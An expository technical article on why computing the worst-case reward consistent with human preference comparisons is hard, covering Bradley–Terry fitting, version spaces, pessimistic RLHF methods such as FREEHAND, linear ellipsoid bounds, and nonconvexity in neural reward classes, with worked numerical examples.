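# The computational hardness of finding the worst reward function consistent with preference data

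## Rewards learned from comparisons, and planning for the worst one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for robots, game-playing agents and the language models behind chatbots. They usually begin by fitting a *reward model*, a function that gives higher scores to the outputs people preferred, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. However, many functions fit the same judgements about equally well, and they can disagree sharply about outputs that nobody judged. A cautious developer can score each candidate behaviour by whichever of these functions rates it lowest, and pick the behaviour with the highest such score. This rule has good statistical guarantees, but it is much less clear whether anyone can compute it when the reward functions are neural networks.

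Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define a *policy* as a possibly randomized rule for selecting actions, and its *value* as its expected cumulative reward, with later rewards discounted. Work on preferences often drops the discount and lets the reward depend on a whole *trajectory* $\tau$, the full sequence of situations and actions. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the trajectory is the prompt and the response. Below, $J(\pi;r)$ is the average reward, under the reward function $r$, of the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces.

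### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to judgements. It takes the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_0$ to be

$$P_r(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give even odds, a gap of 1.1 gives odds of about three to one that the option with the higher reward is preferred, and a gap of 3 raises that probability to about 95%.

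Fitting goes the other way, inferring a reward from $n$ recorded comparisons. A developer first fixes a *reward class* $\mathcal G$, such as the reward functions given by all settings of one network's weights. Each $r$ in the class assigns a probability to the recorded comparisons. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood $\ell(r)$, a sum with one term per comparison. The *maximum-likelihood reward* $\hat r$ is the member of the class with the highest $\ell(r)$.

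Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. People compared A with B a hundred times and chose A 75 times. Nobody compared C with anything. The best fit sets $r(A)-r(B)=\ln 3\approx 1.1$, which reproduces the 75%. A reward that gives A, B and C the values 1.1, 0 and 0.2 has a log-likelihood of about −56.2, the highest possible, and so does one that gives them 1.1, 0 and 2.8. The two rewards differ only in the value of C, which the first ranks below A and the second ranks above it. A policy that maximizes the second reward always answers with C, even though no comparison supports that choice.

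*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes when a finite list of responses avoids this problem. If a graph with a point for each response and a line for each compared pair is connected, the data determine all the rewards up to one shared constant, apart from sampling noise. In the example, C is an isolated point. With language models, most possible responses are isolated points, and their fitted rewards come from how the network generalizes.

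Maximizing a fitted reward makes the resulting mistakes likely, because the reward will be too low on some unfamiliar responses and too high on others. The optimized policy avoids the underrated responses, some of which may have been good, but this loses little if good alternatives remain. The greater danger is that it moves toward the overrated ones. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, illustrate this with slot-machine arms. An arm that the data barely sampled can have the highest estimated payoff by luck, and a greedy rule then picks it over an arm whose high payoff is well documented. More data may not help if it keeps missing the poorly sampled options. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the greedy policy for the maximum-likelihood reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for every sample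 size $n$ above one. The loss of a pessimistic policy there, which ranks actions by a lower bound on their value, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Real reward models show the same pattern. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. For every task and size, the standard deviation of their accuracy on held-out data was at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on summarization and on helpfulness in dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first, out of 16 candidates, more than half the time. This figure alone might overstate the disagreement, because a small difference in scores can change which response ranks first. But reward models from other pretraining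 runs also gave the chosen responses markedly lower scores than the model used to choose them, and reinforcement learning against one model further reduced the agreement among the reward models.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes the problem to a shift in distribution. Developers train the reward model on one population of responses and then apply it to another, produced by the optimized policy. A good fit on the first does not guarantee a good fit on the second. *CriticHack* (2026) cites a related result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that low prediction error need not mean low loss after optimization. In the severe case, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls overoptimization, raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true one.

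### The version space and the max-min objective

If the data cannot choose among rewards, a cautious method keeps all of them. The *version space* consists of every member of the class whose log-likelihood comes within a slack $\zeta$ of the best:

$$\mathcal R=\{\,r\in\mathcal G:\ \ell(r)\ \ge\ \ell(\hat r)-\zeta\,\}.$$

With a slack of 2, the version space in the example contains every reward for which $r(A)-r(B)$ is between about 0.65 and 1.58, which is equivalent to A beating B between 66% and 83% of the time. The reward for C can take any value in the range the class allows.

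Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm called FREEHAND on this set. It is *offline*, meaning that it works from a fixed record of comparisons and collects no more. They call the set a confidence set, while Jiang and Xie use "version space" for the analogous set of value functions. The slack has to be large enough to keep the true reward $r^\star$ in the set. How large depends on how well $r^\star$ fits the data compared with a reward $r$ chosen before anyone sees them. The probability $r$ gives the data, divided by the probability $r^\star$ gives them, averages 1 over data that $r^\star$ generates. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the log-likelihood of $r$ exceeds that of $r^\star$ by at most $\log(1/\delta)$.

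The maximum-likelihood reward depends on the data, though, so the argument must hold for the whole class at once. Zhan and colleagues cover the class with a finite number $M$ of narrow brackets, each a pair of functions that encloses the preference probabilities of nearby rewards, and apply the argument to every bracket. This requires a slack of $\zeta = c\log(M/\delta)$ for a constant $c$. The analysis allows *general function approximation*, with neural networks as well as linear functions, because it uses little about the class except its size, as measured by $M$, and the assumptions that it contains $r^\star$ and that its rewards lie in a bounded range. People's choices must also follow the assumed preference model.

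FREEHAND then returns the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\rm ref}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

For each policy, the minimum selects the reward in the version space under which that policy performs worst. Different policies generally have different worst rewards. The maximum then selects the policy whose worst case is best.

The subtracted term is the average reward of trajectories from a fixed *reference distribution* $\mu_{\rm ref}$. It is needed because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Adding 5 to every response's reward changes no preference probability, so the data can never exclude the shifted function. Minimizing over raw values would therefore push all rewards down together until they reached the edge of the permitted range. Subtracting the reference value inside the minimum cancels the shift and leaves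 how much better the policy is than the reference, which comparisons can constrain.

Suppose that rewards in the example range from 0 to 3 and the reference policy is "always answer B". The policy "always A" then has a worst case of 0.65, "always B" has 0, and "always C" has −2.35, reached when C's reward is 0 and B's is 2.35. FREEHAND chooses A. Without the reference term it would also choose A with a worst case of 0.65, but this would be a lower bound on $r(A)$, whose true value might be 3. However many more people compared A with B, the gap between the worst case and the true value could still be about 1.9, because comparisons don't determine the rewards' common level. With the reference term, the gap is at most 0.93 and goes to zero as comparisons accumulate.

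Other methods that take a worst case over learned rewards must also fix the level of each reward. Eisenstein and colleagues note that each reward model may add its own constant for each prompt, which makes a minimum across models meaningless. They therefore train with a small penalty that draws the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts from each learned reward its average over held-out responses to the same prompt. For FREEHAND, Zhan and colleagues recommend setting $\mu_{\rm ref}$ to the distribution that supplied one side of the recorded pairs. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same likelihood-slack set as FREEHAND, with a min-max objective relative to a reference policy, and collects new comparisons as it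 runs.

### Why only the comparator needs coverage

The case for planning against the worst reward rests on one inequality. Write $V(\pi)$ for the true value of a policy relative to the reference, and $L(\pi)$ for the minimum in FREEHAND's objective. If the version space contains $r^\star$, then $L(\pi)\le V(\pi)$ for every policy, since a minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one member. So $L$ is a *valid lower bound*. Let $\pi_c$ be any policy one would like to match, the *comparator*; it may be the best policy or just a good one. Then

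$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V(\pi_c)-L(\hat\pi)\ \le\ V(\pi_c)-L(\pi_c).$$

The first step holds because $L$ is valid at $\hat\pi$, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $L$. The left side equals the difference in raw value because the reference term is the same for both policies and cancels. So the chosen policy falls short of the comparator's value by at most the amount by which the bound underestimates the comparator. This guarantee does not depend on how loose the bound is for any other policy. In the example, the guarantee against A would be the same whether the bound for C were −2.35 or −2,000.

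For a greedy method that maximizes an estimate $\hat V$, the same steps bound the loss by $[V(\pi_c)-\hat V(\pi_c)]+[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)]$. The second bracket is the overestimate at the policy the method chose. Since that policy isn't known in advance, keeping the overestimate small requires an estimate that is accurate on every policy the search might return. Jiang and Xie call the corresponding data requirement all-policy coverage, whereas the pessimistic method needs only single-policy coverage. All-policy coverage is infeasible for most large problems. In their example of a decision tree where each path is its own policy, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with depth.

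Zhan and colleagues quantify *coverage* with a coefficient $C$. The error of a reward $r$ on a pair of trajectories is how far $r(\tau_0)-r(\tau_1)$ is from the true difference. They average this error with $\tau_0$ drawn from the comparator and $\tau_1$ from the reference, then divide by the root-mean-square error on pairs drawn as the data were. $C$ is the largest such ratio over the reward class, or zero if no ratio is positive. It measures how wrong a reward can be about the comparator when it is nearly right on the comparisons people made. For "always A" in the example, the coefficient is 1 because the data consist of exactly the comparison that matters. For "always C", it is infinite because a reward can be perfect on A against B and wrong about C.

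With this coefficient, and with the environment's dynamics known, their main theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi_c;r^\star)-J(\hat\pi;r^\star)\ \le\ C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c'\log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a constant $c'$. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons. The factor $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest slope over the possible reward gaps. It grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because near-certain preferences say little about the size of a gap; for rewards between 0 and 3 it is already about 22. If the comparator is the reference distribution itself, $C$ is zero, and the theorem promises a policy at least as good as the one that supplied the reference data.

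Pessimism still requires data that cover the comparator, and no offline method can avoid this requirement in general. Zhan and colleagues prove this with small constructions. In one, an agent acts twice, choosing between the same two actions each time. One candidate reward gives 1 for each use of the first action, and the other gives 1 for each use of the second. The data contain only trajectories that use each action once, in either order. Every recorded trajectory therefore totals 1 under both rewards, and every comparison is equally likely to go either way. The two rewards cannot be distinguished from these data, even though the data include every action at every step. Any policy's losses under the two rewards add up to 2. Coverage of single steps is therefore too weak when people judge whole trajectories.

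Later results are similar. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound for all purely offline preference methods, and the bound depends on how well the data cover the target policy. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives a guarantee for choosing among candidate responses by a lower confidence bound. This guarantee also requires the data to cover only the optimal choice.

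### Three computations

All of this takes $\hat\pi$ as given. Computing it requires solving three optimization problems. *Fitting* maximizes the log-likelihood over the reward class, and its result sets the threshold that defines the version space. The *inner minimization* takes a fixed policy and finds the reward in the version space that gives it the lowest value relative to the reference. The *outer search* looks for the policy with the highest such minimum, so it needs either an inner minimization for each policy it evaluates or a way to avoid solving one. Jiang and Xie separate the inner minimization from the outer search in the same way in offline reinforcement learning, treating the worst-case function for a given policy as the output of a subroutine that the policy search calls.

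The theorem assumes that all three are solved exactly. Its $n$ is the number of comparisons, not computer operations, so a method that needs few comparisons can still be impossible to run. In a brief remark, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the max-min step is hard in general and point to a penalized version for practical use.

Errors in the three computations are not equally harmful. If fitting stops short of the true maximum, the threshold $\ell(\hat r)-\zeta$ is too low and the version space is too large. The version space still contains $r^\star$, so the bound remains valid but is looser. If the outer search ends at a policy whose bound is $\varepsilon$ below the best, the inequality above still holds with $\varepsilon$ added to the loss.

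If the inner minimization stops before it reaches the worst reward, it returns a number above the true minimum, which makes an option look safer than it is. That number may no longer be a lower bound on the option's true value. Subtracting a known limit on the error would restore the bound, but a search that gets stuck provides no such limit. In the example, suppose the search for "always C" starts from the fitted reward, with values 1.1, 0 and 2.8, and fails to move. It returns a worst case of 2.8 instead of the correct −2.35, so "always C" wrongly ranks above "always A", whose correct worst case is 0.65. The outer search will tend to find such errors because it looks for the option with the highest worst case, and a failed minimization overstates that value.

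## Linear rewards: a case where the worst reward is easy to compute

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a short formula gives each policy's worst value exactly, so the inner minimization can't get stuck. Zhu and colleagues study this case. They describe each prompt-response pair by a vector $\phi$ of $d$ numbers, fixed in advance, and assume that the true reward is $\theta^{\star\top}\phi$ for some unknown weight vector $\theta^\star$. For a language model, the features usually come from a pretrained network with its last layer removed.

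A policy's value is then also linear in the weights. The policy's *feature shift* $x$ is the average feature vector of the trajectories it produces, minus a reference vector $v$, such as the average features of the reference distribution. Under weights $\theta$, the policy's value relative to the reference is $\theta^\top x$. The inner minimization therefore depends on the policy only through the $d$ entries of $x$, however complicated the policy is.

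### The minimum over an ellipsoid

For the $i$-th comparison, let $z_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two options. The *data matrix* $\Sigma=\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ is large in directions along which the compared options often differed. Around the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$, it defines an ellipsoid of plausible weights,

$$\mathcal E=\{\theta:\ (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta^2\},$$

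which is narrow in directions with plenty of data and long in the others. The number $\beta$ sets its overall size.

To find the lowest value of $\theta^\top x$ in this set, substitute $u=\Sigma^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)$. The ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius $\beta$, and the value becomes $\hat\theta^\top x+u^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}x$. The last term is lowest when $u$ has length $\beta$ and points directly away from $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$. Hence

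$$\min_{\theta\in\mathcal E}\theta^\top x=\hat\theta^\top x-\beta\,\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},\qquad \|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x},$$

and the worst weights are $\hat\theta-\beta\,\Sigma^{-1}x/\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. The worst value is the estimated value minus a penalty, which is large when the policy shifts features that the comparisons rarely tested. After factoring $\Sigma$ once, a computer needs roughly $d^2$ operations per policy.

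Zhu and colleagues apply this formula to preference data and call the method "pessimistic MLE" (maximum likelihood estimator). They divide $\Sigma$ by the number of comparisons and add a small multiple of the identity matrix, so that the inverse exists even when the data don't cover some direction. They also limit the length of the weight vector, but the formula leaves out this limit. Leaving it out can only lower the minimum, so the result is still a valid lower bound, though sometimes looser than necessary.

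The choice of $v$ affects the penalty. In their illustration, two actions have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so comparing them tests only the second feature. With $v=0$, the penalty for the action $(1,1)$ grows without limit as the added multiple of the identity shrinks. With $v=(1,0)$, the untested first feature cancels and the penalty stays bounded. They suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

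If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the formula underestimates a comparator with shift $x_c$ by at most $2\beta\|x_c\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, so the chosen policy can lose to the comparator by at most that amount. The norm serves the same purpose as the coverage coefficient did for FREEHAND. Zhu and colleagues prove that when this norm is bounded and there are enough features and data, no method can improve on their method's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor. So in the linear case, a statistically near-optimal method also has an inner minimization that a computer can solve almost instantly.

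### An example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose a chatbot's responses have two features, directness and humour. In 100 comparisons, the responses differed by one unit of directness, and people chose the more direct response 73 times. In another 16, they differed by half a unit of humour, and people chose the funnier one 9 times. The maximum-likelihood weights are about $(1,\,0.5)$. The data matrix is diagonal, with entries 100 for directness and $16\times 0.5^2=4$ for humour. We set the radius $\beta$ to 2 to keep the arithmetic simple, but a strong guarantee would require a larger radius.

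A plain policy is one unit more direct than the reference and equally funny, so its shift is $(1,0)$. A joking policy has the shift $(1,1)$.

| Policy | Shift | Estimated value | Penalty | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0) | 1.0 | $2\sqrt{0.01}=0.20$ | 0.80 |
| Joking | (1, 1) | 1.5 | $2\sqrt{0.01+0.25}\approx1.02$ | 0.48 |

The joking policy has the higher estimate but the lower worst value, and almost all of its penalty comes from humour. Its worst weights, about $(0.96,\,-0.48)$, describe people who like directness nearly as much as estimated but dislike jokes, a possibility that 16 nearly even choices can't rule out. If the entry for humour rose from 4 to 9 and the estimate stayed the same, the joking policy's worst value would rise to 0.804, above the other policy's.

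Individually, the weight on directness can be as low as 0.8 within the ellipsoid, and the weight on humour as low as −0.5. A developer who combined these limits would give the joking policy a worst value of 0.3. The ellipsoid excludes that combination because weights that are far from their estimates on both features fit the data worse than weights that are far off on only one.

For the plain policy, the worst weights are $(0.8,\,0.5)$ instead, and under those weights the joking policy scores 1.3 and wins. Replacing the estimate with one cautious reward function and then optimizing as usual is therefore not enough.

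### Keeping the exact likelihood set

FREEHAND's version space, which the slack $\zeta$ in log-likelihood defines, is not an ellipsoid. With linear rewards, a comparison in which the person chose the option with the larger feature vector by $z$ contributes

$$-\log\sigma(\theta^\top z)=\log\big(1+e^{-\theta^\top z}\big)$$

to the negative log-likelihood. This function is convex in $\theta$: on a line between any two weight vectors, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Sums of convex functions are convex, and the points at which a convex function stays below a threshold form a convex set. The version space is therefore convex, and the inner minimization minimizes a linear function over it.

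This is a convex program. It has no closed-form solution in general, but any local minimum is also the global minimum, and standard algorithms reach it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. In the example, a slack of 0.5 gives a version space about as large as the ellipsoid. A solver finds a worst value of about 0.77 for the plain policy and 0.47 for the joking one, with worst weights of $(0.95,\,-0.48)$ for the latter. The lack of a closed form only adds some computing time. Fitting the reward has no closed form either, but Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that standard methods solve it efficiently because it is ordinary logistic regression.

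Convexity also removes the danger of stopping early. For any multiplier $\eta\ge0$, the number

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\theta^\top x+\eta\,\big(\ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\theta)-\zeta\big)\Big]$$

cannot exceed the true worst value, because the second term is zero or negative everywhere in the version space. The best multiplier makes the two equal. A solver that approaches the minimum from both sides can therefore report how large its remaining error might be, and subtracting that error restores a valid lower bound.

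The ellipsoid is an outer approximation to this set. Let $\kappa$ again be the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest slope. Moving from $\hat\theta$ to $\theta$ lowers the log-likelihood by at least $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta)/2\kappa$, so an ellipsoid with $\beta^2=2\kappa\zeta$ contains the whole version space. In the earlier comparison of responses A and B, the exact set with a slack of 2 allowed gaps between 0.65 and 1.58. For rewards between 0 and 3, $\kappa$ is about 22, and the ellipsoid allows gaps between 0.16 and 2.04, a range about twice as wide. Using the sigmoid's slope at the estimate instead would give 0.64 to 1.56, which is much closer but excludes some gaps in the exact set.

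Schlaginhaufen and colleagues likewise derive their ellipsoid from a likelihood-based set. Its radius grows with $\sqrt\kappa$, whereas the radius in Zhu and colleagues' analysis grows with $\kappa$. An ellipsoid based on the actual curvature of the log-likelihood could avoid this dependence on $\kappa$, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep the simpler matrix because updating it and its inverse after each comparison takes little computation.

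Even with linear rewards, a poor choice of confidence set can make the problem nonconvex. An example comes from *logistic bandits*, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option with features $z$ and receives a yes with probability $\sigma(\theta^{\star\top} z)$ and a no otherwise. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $z$ as the difference between two options. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, began with a confidence set that weights errors by a matrix depending on $\theta$. Because that set is not convex, they also gave a convex relaxation, which contains every $\theta$ whose loss is close to the minimum and has only a slightly weaker statistical guarantee. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) credits this kind of set with the best guarantees and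 numerical performance then available, and *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) still uses it. For responses with more than two outcomes, *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) also starts from a nonconvex set and replaces it with a convex one.

### Pessimism and optimism

Unlike FREEHAND, systems that collect new comparisons as they learn often score each policy by its *most* favourable plausible reward, so that they try options whose value is still uncertain. For a single policy, this optimistic score is as easy to compute as the pessimistic one. Over the ellipsoid it is $\hat\theta^\top x+\beta\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, which differs from the pessimistic score only in the sign of the norm, but that sign makes a large difference to the outer search.

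The pessimistic score is a minimum of linear functions of $x$, so it is concave (its graph curves downward) and has no separate peaks. The set of achievable shifts is convex if a policy may start by randomly choosing which of several other policies to follow. In the example, the plain policy scores 0.8 and the joking policy 0.48, but following the joking policy 11.5% of the time and the plain one otherwise scores about 0.83, because this small amount of joking adds more to the estimate than to the penalty. Repeatedly adjusting any starting mixture of the two to raise its score leads to this one.

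The same approach works for tasks with many steps if the environment is small, its dynamics are known and rewards add up over steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the distribution over situation-action pairs that the policy generates. Linear equations and inequalities define the set of possible occupancy measures, and the average features are linear in the occupancy measure, so the outer search is also a convex problem.

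The optimistic score is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. Its highest points therefore lie at corners of the set of achievable shifts, and several corners may be separate peaks. Suppose there is also a solemn policy with the shift $(1,-1)$, as direct as the others but less funny than the reference. Its optimistic score is 1.52, compared with 1.2 for the plain policy and 2.52 for the joking one. Gradually mixing more jokes into the solemn policy lowers the score at first, so a search that starts there and moves in small steps stops at 1.52. With two features a developer can check every corner, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features or situations.

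Schlaginhaufen and colleagues conclude that optimistic methods for preference data lead to a convex maximization problem, which is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance unless P equals NP. They credit Efroni and colleagues (2021) with showing that maximizing such a bonus is intractable even in small environments with known dynamics. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same objection to two online methods that search for the pair of policies with the most uncertain difference in features. To avoid the problem, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues draw the weights at random from a distribution around the estimate and run ordinary reinforcement learning on the resulting reward. The problem doesn't arise for a short list of options, because a computer can evaluate the optimistic score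 of each one. The relaxation by Abeille and colleagues is tractable in this case.

A minimax argument also shows why pessimism is easier. For any weights $\theta$, let $f(\theta)$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve under them. Computing $f(\theta)$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a known reward, and $f$ is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. Since the value $\theta^\top x$ is linear in $\theta$ and in $x$ separately, and both sets are convex, a standard minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and minimum, so the max-min value equals the minimum of $f$ over the ellipsoid. Because $f$ and the ellipsoid are convex, finding this minimum is tractable whenever the ordinary reinforcement learning problem is. In the example, the minimum is at weights of about $(0.83,\,0)$, under which the plain and joking policies both score 0.83. Optimism instead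 requires maximizing $f$ over the same ellipsoid.

### Known features and vast response spaces

The formula assumes that the features are fixed before anyone looks at the comparisons and that the true reward is linear in them. If the features omit an important quality of a response, the ellipsoid may not contain any weights that describe people's preferences, and the lower bound can fail. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network. They acknowledge that the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, adjusted the whole reward network, not just its last layer. Some methods apply a similar penalty to learned features. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalize responses far from typical ones in a learned space, measuring distance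 with an inverse covariance matrix, and call this equivalent to a pessimistic objective within that space.

The outer search can also remain hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 fragments. The formula scores any one of them quickly but doesn't find the best one. Concavity helps little, because a general mixture needs a separate probability for every response. Developers instead adjust the weights of a language model, and the average features of its responses are not a linear function of those weights.

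Restricting the search to a few policies may not make it easy, even when the reward is known. In *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes*, Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2018) consider policies formed by averaging the action probabilities of several given policies. They prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, as is approximating it to arbitrary accuracy. Mixing was easy in the example because the system picked one policy at the start and kept to it. Averaging at every step can lead to situations that none of the original policies would reach, and the value is no longer linear in the averaging weights. This difficulty in the pessimistic method comes from planning in general, not from the minimization over rewards.

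### Listing a small set of rewards

When the reward class is a short list, the inner minimization doesn't require convexity, so the candidates can be neural networks of any kind. A developer computes the log-likelihood of each candidate, discards those outside the slack, evaluates the policy under the rest and takes the lowest value. If the environment is also small and known, the outer search is a linear program that maximizes a number $t$ subject to the policy's relative value being at least $t$ under every remaining reward.

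However, the guarantee requires the true reward to be on the list or close to something on it, which usually takes a very long list. Zhan and colleagues show that, for linear rewards, the logarithm of the number of brackets needed to cover the class grows at most in proportion to the number of features, apart from a factor that depends on the precision. A grid with ten values for each of 20 weights has $10^{20}$ members. The slack and the sample-size bound depend on the logarithm of this number, which is only about 46, so the grid's size is not a problem statistically. But a computer that checked a billion members per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

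## Why neural reward classes make the minimization nonconvex

A neural network has too many possible weight settings to list, so a developer has to search among them. The usual search starts from one setting and adjusts the weights in small steps, as in ordinary training, to lower the policy's value while staying inside the version space. For linear rewards, this search reaches the worst reward because the problem is convex. For neural rewards, it can stop before reaching the worst reward, even though the loss and the policy's value are still convex as functions of the rewards themselves.

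### Convex in the rewards, nonconvex in the weights

The negative log-likelihood is convex in the rewards of the individual responses, just as it was in the weights of a linear reward. The policy's value is linear in these rewards because it is an average of them. If every response could take any reward independently of the others, the version space would be convex and the inner minimization would be a convex program.

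In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues work with the rewards directly, using one unknown for each combination of state and action in a small environment. They assume no preference model and express comparisons as linear constraints, so the acceptable rewards form a polyhedron that linear programming can search. They note that pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning often lead to nonconvex problems instead.

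The drawback is that independent rewards carry no information from one response to another. Nearly every response from a language model would be like the earlier response C, which nobody had compared with anything, so its worst reward would be the lowest one allowed.

A network avoids this by computing all rewards from the same weights, but this restriction also makes the set of possible reward functions nonconvex. A convex set of functions contains the average of any two of its members. The average of two networks with 100 hidden units each is a network with up to 200 hidden units, and usually no network with 100 units can reproduce it. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the functions a network of fixed size can express form a convex set only if the activation function, the nonlinear function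 applied at each unit, is a polynomial, and no common activation function is. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) depicts the set as a star, in which the line segment from a constant function to any member stays inside the set, but the segment between two other members generally doesn't.

If the unknowns are the network's weights, as in training, the set to search is convex, such as a box when each weight has an upper and a lower limit. But each reward is then a nonlinear function of the weights, so the negative log-likelihood and the policy's value need not be convex. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes the two units identical, which usually changes the function. The midpoint between two equally good fits can therefore be a bad fit.

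### A reward with two weights

A small example shows how a search goes wrong. Let the reward be

$$r(y)=uv\,f_1(y)+(u+v)\,f_2(y),\qquad u,v\in[-2,2],$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are known features of a response and $u$ and $v$ are the weights. Products like $uv$ arise in networks because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. The reference response has $f_1=f_2=0$, so its reward is always zero.

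Suppose that two responses differ by 1 in $f_1$ and not at all in $f_2$, and that people chose the one with the larger $f_1$ in 73 of 100 comparisons. The gap in reward is $uv$, so the log-likelihood is

$$\ell=73\log\sigma(uv)+27\log\sigma(-uv).$$

The log-likelihood is highest at $uv=\ln(73/27)\approx0.995$, so $u=v=1$ nearly maximizes it. With a slack of 2, the version space contains the weights with $uv$ between about 0.56 and 1.46. These weights have the same sign, so the version space has two separate regions, one where both are positive and one where both are negative. Any path between them passes through $uv=0$, where the log-likelihood is about 11 below its maximum.

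Now take the policy that always gives a new response with $f_1=0$ and $f_2=1$. Its value is $u+v$.

| Weights | $u$ | $v$ | $uv$ | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Where the search stops | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| An equally good fit | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| True worst reward | −2 | −0.73 | 1.46 | −2.73 |

From $u=v=1$, descent lowers both weights until $uv$ reaches 0.56. It stops there because any small step that stays in the version space raises $u+v$. It returns 1.49 as the worst value, but the correct value is −2.73, which is in the region with negative weights.

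The comparisons tested only $f_1$, so they don't show whether people like or dislike $f_2$. This would not hinder a search over linear rewards, which could gradually lower the coefficient of $f_2$ from 2 to −2 while keeping the coefficient of $f_1$ at 1. Here the coefficients of $f_1$ and $f_2$ are $uv$ and $u+v$, so the halfway point would need $uv=1$ and $u+v=0$. That gives $-u^2=1$, which no real weights satisfy.

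Collecting more data can create this trap. With the same share of wins but about 18 or fewer comparisons, $uv=0$ would be within the slack, so the two regions would be joined and descent could cross between them. Further comparisons shrink the version space until it splits in two.

Restarting the search from random weights would soon solve this example, but a search can stall even in the correct region. If it starts at $u=v=-1$ and keeps the two weights exactly equal, it reaches a stationary point with a value of −2.42 and needs a small disturbance to continue to −2.73. Restarts also become less effective as the network grows. Suppose a reward is the sum of 30 copies of this one, each with its own weights, features and 100 comparisons, and a policy uses the untested feature of every copy. Only one of the $2^{30}$ combinations of signs contains the worst reward, so a random start has about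 a one-in-a-billion chance of landing in the correct region. Someone who knew the structure could solve each copy separately, but a general search of a network's weights doesn't have that information. This example shows how one method fails but doesn't prove that every method must.

### Searching too little and enclosing too much

A developer who trusted the result of 1.49 would conclude that the new response beats the reference by at least that much. But if the true weights were $u=v=-1$, the new response would be worse by 2. The search covered only part of the version space, so the minimum it found was too high to be a valid lower bound.

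The same problem arises in research on classifiers, where the set of near-optimal models is called a *Rashomon set*. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that computing this set exactly for a neural network is generally intractable. It trains the same architecture repeatedly with different sources of randomness and keeps the models that perform nearly as well as the best one, calling the result an empirical Rashomon set because it contains only models that these training procedures can reach. An ensemble of reward models samples the version space in a similar way.

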